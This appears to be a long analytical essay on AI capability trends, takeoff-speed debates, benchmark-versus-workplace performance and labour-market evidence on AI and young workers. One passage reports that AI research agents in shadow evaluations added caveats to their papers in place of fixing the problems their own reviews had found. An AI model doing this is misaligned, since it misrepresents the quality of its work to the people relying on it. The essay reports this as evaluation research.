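Having several suppliers can help adoption in other ways. According to Anthropic's announcements, customers lost access to Fable 5 for a period, and a firm with a second supplier could have kept working. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building.

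Some abilities remain restricted even when several companies have them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and sends those requests to an older model. Organisations that want the same model with fewer restrictions have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anyone who judges availability by counting the companies with a capable model will therefore overestimate what employers can buy.

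### Smooth progress can still have sudden effects

Paul Christiano has long argued that competition makes progress smoother. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. When many people work in a field, they find the easy improvements quickly and leave few large jumps for anyone else. He expects big leaps mostly in fields where few people have worked.

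Christiano's main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of a debate that began in 2008. The two argued at length in 2021.

Yudkowsky replied that small changes can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear chain reaction, physicists had a pile of uranium and graphite that was almost critical but produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make each model as useful as possible. Developers therefore have a reason to find and sell the intermediate versions.

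Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024 looks smooth, as Christiano would expect. Thirteen reasoning models have set a record, all within about 2 points (about two months' progress) of a straight line. Competition accounts for some of this smoothness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 2.8 points in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised it by another 2 in December. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the record would have jumped by 4.8 points in December. The main exception is the 6.6-point rise in a single day when reasoning models arrived.

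Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on a question they both answered in advance. In 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. That is modest evidence, but it shows that someone who expects smooth progress can be badly surprised by its speed.

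Progress can be both smooth and fast. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff only requires that world output double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which is faster than in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Tom Davidson, whose model Astral Codex Ten also reviews, expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The reviewer compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

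How suddenly work changes also depends on how much employers differ in the model performance they require before adopting AI. Suppose each employer adopts it when the best model reaches that employer's required score, and the top score rises by 14 points a year. If the required scores are spread evenly over 70 points, a fifth of employers adopt AI each year for five years. If they all fall within 14 points, every employer adopts it within a year.

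Competition could make the second case more abrupt. A single company might not have enough computing power to serve every new customer at once, and it could raise its price to limit demand. With ten suppliers, capacity and price would limit adoption less. But the slow view's main obstacles, such as checking, liability and reorganisation, differ a great deal between a bank, a hospital and an advertising agency, so they should spread adoption out however many companies sell the models.

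### Models that companies keep to themselves

Comparisons of public models may understate the leaders' advantage. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and use them with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary customers do. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already had a newer internal model when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. He considers the two models reasonably close in ability, but a rival that matched Mythos 5.2 on the day of its release would still have been behind Anthropic.

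AI-assisted research could widen the gap between leading companies and their rivals. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a rival, and its models then double its research speed while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress at the old pace and the rival one, so the rival is 16 months behind at its own speed.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that a lead of a given length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, a two-month lead is worth as much as a four-month lead was before. Soft takeoff means gradual progress, and DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world. The review suggests that a lead of between four months and three years might be enough for a DSA, whereas for much of history even 30 years would not have been. Commercial advantages could grow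 in the same way.

So far there is little sign in public models that AI-assisted research gives one company a lasting advantage. Progress had apparently sped up far more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, yet both companies were at the top of the index in November. Open-weight models went from three months behind to four, but in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about 5 points of the record. If AI-assisted research does give one company a lasting advantage, the gap between public models should start to grow in 2027, unless the leader stops releasing its best ones.

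An unreleased model can change work only inside the company that built it. If the leader kept its best models private for a year while progress continued at the recent pace, customers could see a jump of 14 points at its next release, more than twice the largest step since GPT-4. That would happen only if no rival had released something similar in the meantime. With rivals a few months behind, the jump would be far smaller, and the leader would have lost a year's sales to them. A sudden jump for employers is therefore more likely if fewer companies remain at the frontier.

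## Whether test scores carry over to paid work

By late 2026, employers could choose among several models with excellent test scores. Models with better scores also get more real work done, but they fail at much shorter jobs than their scores suggest. In February, METR's central estimate was that the best public model could complete half of twelve-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents, using newer models, completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The gap has several causes, some of which matter more to employers than to people forecasting what models will be able to do.

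### Why tests flatter the models

*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores every task, which rules out most questions of taste or priorities. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to manage a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether models will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't do a simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the real one. But the list does explain why success on the benchmark isn't enough to show that a model could do the job.

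Suppose a manager asks a clerk why a supplier's invoice is higher than the order. A test would give the model the order, the invoice and the contract, and only one answer would be right. In an office, the explanation might be that a colleague agreed to a rush delivery by phone. The clerk has to know whom to ask, and may discover that the manager wants to know whether to keep using the supplier. Lee likewise writes that, in workplaces generally, goals change during a project and people may still disagree at the end about whether someone did the work well.

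Reinforcement learning probably widens the gap between test scores and performance in paid work. Like a benchmark, it needs a score for each attempt, so models improve most on the kinds of tasks that are easiest to test, even if developers never train them on the test itself.

Automatic scoring can also pass work that an employer would reject. The programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's solution. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study that found, according to its title, that the projects' maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass. Working code can still be hard to read or hard to change later.

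### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 test models on tasks drawn from paid work and use human judges. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other people in the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

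In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons and GPT-5 about 39%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. A model exactly as good as the experts would win or tie at least half the time. Judges usually liked GPT-5.4's work at least as much as the expert's.

Each GDPval task comes with the necessary files and a full description of what to produce, and the model delivers once, without questions or revisions. If paid work consisted of such tasks, employers would already have little reason to hire experts for them. When OpenAI shortened the descriptions so that the model had to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. The score also treats all losses alike, though an employer would mind a wrong dosage in a report much more than slightly dull writing.

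The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Judges compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

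Models of the same generation scored very differently on the two benchmarks, partly because the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video and 3D design, which language models handled badly. Its projects are also longer, and a client rejects the whole project if one important part is wrong.

The 2.5% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because it describes models that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have long since replaced. Low scores on a new benchmark often don't last. Superforecasters expected 13% on MATH, for example, which proved too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored just over 50% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, which gives a rough idea of how much agents have improved. Agents at that level are useful but far from dependable, and their test scores may not carry over to paid work.

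### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

An AI company can check how well agents do the real work its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) was the first detailed account of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

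The headline figures in OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, measure how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These averages combine kinds of work with very different results. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

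| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Programming comes last, which is surprising because it is supposed to be what models do best. This is probably because the code has to fit into a large private system that changes every week and serves hundreds of millions of people, so knowing that system matters more than knowing how to program. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, is repetitive, and it is fairly clear what counts as trouble.

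Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of the requests were for monitoring and half for serving code, the rates in the table would average 52%. If researchers learned to send three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the average would rise to about 66% with no change in the model. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, because people tend to try harder tasks on a better model. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, so the true improvement may well be larger than the figures show.

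The September figures leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, so even a company's records of real use lean towards tasks that someone can check. Tests also leave out work with no clear outcome.

### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to estimate how long a task can be before agents fall below 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The rule of thumb that links Epoch AI's index to METR's time horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also mentions a chart by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal index, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

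A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real horizons doubled every four months, they would reach nine hours in about 20 months, and the gap would amount to a delay. Naam argues the gap is worse than a delay, because between June and October OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly than predicted from the benchmarks.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check using METR's logistic curve. With a typical task length of 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the two groups' success rates are just enough to determine the curve for each month.

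| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards and this calculation makes no such adjustment. The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Still, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

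People can look at the same company's data and disagree about whether progress in real work is fast. If it doubled every five months, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would grow to nine hours in about two years. At the pace in the last row, it would take nearly eight years. Neither estimate is reliable enough to plan on, but an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five has gained much less in 2026 than one who is willing to check everything and throw away half.

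The 80% horizon can stay short even when models improve, because some failures have nothing to do with the length of the task. A researcher may ask for something impossible or too vague to understand, or the agent's tools may break. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, and he says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. In the rough calculation, however, the 80% horizon depends heavily on how many requests can't succeed for such reasons. The agents' horizon on the other requests is 26 minutes if one in ten can't succeed and about an hour if one in four can't, which is still only a ninth of the benchmark-based estimate.

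The other possible explanation is that the two datasets measure human time differently. METR timed newcomers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, and impossible requests could account for the rest.

It's therefore quite possible that METR measured the models' ability correctly and Naam is right about their usefulness. Removing impossible requests and slow human testers from the comparison makes sense when predicting what models will be able to do and when, but an employer can't remove them. The agent has to beat the firm's own expert staff, and managers will keep making vague requests. Naam's figures are closer to what matters for jobs, though they come from two companies, and nobody outside can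 check how OpenAI or Google classified the tasks.

These companies are unusual workplaces. Their staff know how to use models better than almost anyone, and the companies can afford to pay for heavy use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, about two weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker. An insurance office would probably get worse results, except where its work is more repetitive than AI research.

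### Tests of judgement

METR's revised suite of November 2026 includes tasks that software can't score. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests for AI systems, which is the job of METR's own researchers. Those researchers marked the results and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend looks more encouraging than the current level of performance. METR rated the designs of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A design can be above the bar and still not be useful, for example if it is a competent proposal for a test that nobody needs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to mark each attempt by hand, so there will be far fewer results than for programming,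 and the experts will sometimes disagree.

Researchers at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on a larger piece of open-ended work. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main question of a finished but unpublished scientific paper, so it can't have seen the answer. The paper's authors, who are well placed to judge the agent's work, then review it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the first two cases. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and the original papers' authors firmly rejected both results.

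The agents' logs are more informative than the verdict. The agents came up with research directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews turned up problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of fixing the problems. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

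There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But most of these failures don't depend on the reviewers' taste. An employee who abandoned a project on the first day and spent the other five days writing up what was left would also get a bad review. A time horizon measured on well-specified tasks doesn't predict this kind of failure.

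METR has compared the costs of AI agents and people on open-ended work with an easily measured result. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a person for the same money, and above which the person achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

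METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work to make the training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster at METR's estimated rate. The longest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and if the easy improvements came first, the next 1% would cost more than $2,500 for people too. Most of the human time had gone into ideas that didn't work, so anyone who could identify the good ideas in advance would save most of the money.

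OpenAI's staff think people still have this advantage. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

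### From faster tasks to more software

A model that can complete a task may not save anyone time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Using AI made the programmers take 19% longer, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

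The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects thoroughly, so they had little to gain from a model without that knowledge. The result doesn't prove that AI fails to help programmers in general, though it became famous as proof of that. Cui, Demirer, Musolff and colleagues analysed three earlier experiments together, covering nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained the most. People in METR's trial also judged their own speed surprisingly badly, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them.

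METR has since changed its view, and its *Progress Report* says that recent models speed programmers up materially. In the raw data from the follow-up study, programmers who had also taken part in the first study needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

METR thinks the true effect was larger, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and 10% on the rest. The average saving is 30%. If the programmer submits only the tasks where AI saves 10%, to avoid the risk of having to do the others without AI, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

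Agents also make the time spent on each task a misleading measure. A programmer might do three tasks by hand in 40 minutes each, or two hours in total. With three agents running in parallel, each task might take an hour. Each task then takes 50% longer, but all three are finished in half the time. METR now considers its original design unreliable for these reasons and is looking at other methods, such as using records of agents' sessions to estimate the time saved.

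Finishing tasks also does not guarantee better products. OpenAI is a useful example because its data cover every step from the use of agents to the resulting models. Agent use rose 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Researchers wrote more code, and in August they ran more experiments each than in any month since records began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. Some teams held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments, but fewer people came, and one team stopped holding sessions.

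The researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or in a separate question 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. In another poll, 27 out of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career human engineer. The choices were hypothetical, and METR's trial is a reason to be cautious about such answers, but a preference this lopsided is hard to explain as flattery of the product.

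The pace of model improvement has changed much less than the use of agents. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI gives for the frontier since late 2024. In the same year, agents went from helping occasionally to working several times as many hours as the staff.

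The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the agents. Most of the growth in their use came after May 2026, and research from that summer may not have reached a finished model by October. The two rates also come from different versions of the index. If the agents are as useful as the researchers think, OpenAI's pace should rise visibly during 2027. If it stays near 16 points a year while agent use keeps growing, most of the extra work will have gone into tasks that were not limiting the company's progress.

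## What has happened to jobs, hiring and output

Few employers use AI as heavily as OpenAI does. About 20% of American firms use it at all, according to the most conservative measure, a US Census Bureau survey. The survey is cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Employers have not laid off workers on a large scale because of AI. They do seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that models do well, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

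### How much employers use AI

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services. It now asks about any use, so a furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts counts today but might not have before. Part of any rise in reported use across that date is therefore due to the change in wording.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Over 40% of workers in a household survey use AI at work. More than half of the business customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, pay for AI, and a survey of executives puts use at over 80% of employees. Much of the difference comes from how the surveys weight firms. The Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. A Federal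 Reserve report cited by SIEPR found that the surveys differ far less once they all weight firms by employment.

The share of working time is more informative. Rai, in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*, cites a JP Morgan Wealth Management estimate that AI assists about 6% of American work hours, although it could in theory affect nearly two thirds of tasks. If 40% of workers account for those hours, they use AI for about 15% of their time, or six hours in a 40-hour week. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI does 1.4% of work. The 6% is much higher probably because an hour can count as "assisted" even if AI did little of the work.

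Most firms that have adopted AI have made few other changes. According to SIEPR, a McKinsey survey found that most businesses were still experimenting and that only a few large companies had gone beyond pilot projects. Firms that use AI typically do so in one or two parts of the business, or only occasionally. In the Census data, 5% of firms report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their spending on AI had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

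### The 19% gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

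They found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

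The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in other jobs. One would expect the opposite if firms were dismissing people to make room for AI. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, but not in jobs where they mostly worked through tasks with it. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two kinds of job differently. The gap also tended to be largest in the states that use Claude most.

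The study does not establish a cause, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Employment of young workers did about 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The most awkward result is that this gap halved to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The lower estimate is better if something other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But if AI is replacing what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and the higher estimate is better.

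Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained 13 points up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, returning exposed occupations to their old relative position by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

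The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points at the ADP firms but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an interval from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs gained ground in the survey. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Bureau weights respondents. Some young people may also have found jobs at small or new firms, which are scarce in the ADP sample.

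*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their update, also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The 19% figure is therefore a fair description of large American firms that use ADP, but is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Studies that found little or no effect

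In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large Danish surveys of chatbot use to official data on earnings and hours, then compared changes for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes for those that did not. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

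In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the first reasoning models had only just appeared. Danish workers gained new tasks, such as checking AI's output, but the amount of work they did showed no visible change. Those who used chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

American unemployment figures show no special problem in exposed jobs either. SIEPR finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic also supports the conclusion that unemployment has not risen faster among exposed workers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but the finding does not obviously serve that interest, because the company's chief executive has predicted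 a much worse outcome.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such results can depend on method. The researchers used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2025. A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that exposure to language models had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points. But unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT. When the researchers built a comparison group that matched the exposed occupations' earlier path, the effect on unemployment almost disappeared. They also found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 in 2010 prices.

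The rise in average earnings may not be entirely good news, because some of it could come from firms hiring fewer young people. If a team has nine people earning $2,000 a week and a junior earning $1,000, average pay is $1,900. If the junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $2,000 although nobody has had a raise.

SIEPR also cites a study by Ramp's economists in which firms that adopted AI increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on new software.

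Brookings, an American research institute, reviewed the evidence and found it inconclusive, and it judged claims of harm to particular groups premature. One reason is that measures of exposure to AI don't match measures of its use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on what AI could do but low on what people use it for, so the choice of measure affects which jobs a study counts as exposed. Brookings also reports that the mix of occupations has changed at about the same pace since ChatGPT's release as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is evidence against a sudden change so far, though both earlier technologies eventually changed a great deal of work.

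### Why the results differ

Most of these findings can be true together. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by hiring less. If 30 of its 100 junior staff move on each year and it hires only 24 replacements, it has 94 juniors a year later. This hurts the people it would otherwise have hired, and the statistics can easily miss them. American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not appear in any occupation, exposed or not. The overall unemployment rate for recent graduates does include them. According to SIEPR, it was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

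Averages over all ages also hide the effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point divergence, the missing jobs would come to at most 1.2% of total employment. If all the young staff at a workplace had exposed jobs and made up a tenth of its workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total hours by 1.9%, a reduction the Danish study could not have ruled out.

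Some displaced workers were freelancers rather than employees. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's payment records to follow firms that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT's release. By spring 2025, more than half had stopped. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose by only three cents for each dollar that marketplace spending fell. In the next most reliant group, it rose by 30 cents. This is some of the most direct evidence of displacement, but the marketplaces accounted for only 0.66% of the firms' spending even in late 2021. The firms may also have hired staff to do some of the work.

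| Evidence | Period | Finding | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25 in exposed jobs | Jobs that young people found at firms outside the sample |
| American Community Survey | 2022 to 2024 | 2-point gap at ages 22–25 | A gap of up to 5.5 points, and anything since 2024 |
| Danish records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Two years from ChatGPT's release | No effect on earnings or hours | Average effects of up to 2%, and larger ones in small groups |
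| Unemployment by exposure (SIEPR) | 2022 to 2026 | No faster rise in exposed jobs | Graduates who never got a first job |
| Household survey (Chen and colleagues) | To August 2025 | Unemployment unchanged, earnings up | Lower hiring of young people, which can raise average pay |

The causes are harder to agree on. Brookings describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in which job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. AI can't have caused a decline that started before firms had anything useful to adopt. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

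Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their 18-point estimate doesn't change when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that excluding technology firms and computer jobs makes little difference. They concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. The timing after 2022 is a better argument for them, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

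Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New recruits learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers have less reason to hire them. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring became much weaker once they allowed for remote work. Using the same measure of remote work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler's data come from online profiles and job adverts rather than payrolls, which may be why the results differ.

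SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then, models were better and more firms were using them. AI is therefore a fairly good explanation for part of the fall in junior hiring since 2024, but it doesn't explain the 2022 fall well.

### The autumn of 2026

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published the report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe its main finding, that the United States has 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has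 gained 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which fits the ADP data. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. But the estimate of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall.

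Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduces American job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaces people and adds about 9,000 where it helps them, for a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. If AI had reduced job growth by 25,000 in every month since ChatGPT's release, the total would be about 1.2 million. The effect was presumably much smaller at first, so on Goldman's figures much of the white-collar shortfall has other causes. Data-centre building has also created construction jobs, which hide some of the weakness in office employment and could disappear if the building slows.

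Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, or 28% of the month's total, according to the firm's figures in the German article *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). That brought the year's AI total to 142,393, about 21% of all announced cuts. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that that total was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025.

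These numbers are small relative to the American labour market. Employers eliminate about 29 million jobs in an ordinary year, by the Goldman figure quoted earlier, so the cuts attributed to AI equal about 0.5% of that total. If all 142,393 people affected had worked in the most exposed fifth of the workforce and none had found another job, unemployment in that group would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the year before (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), though much of that fall came from the government, which had announced an exceptional number of cuts in 2025.

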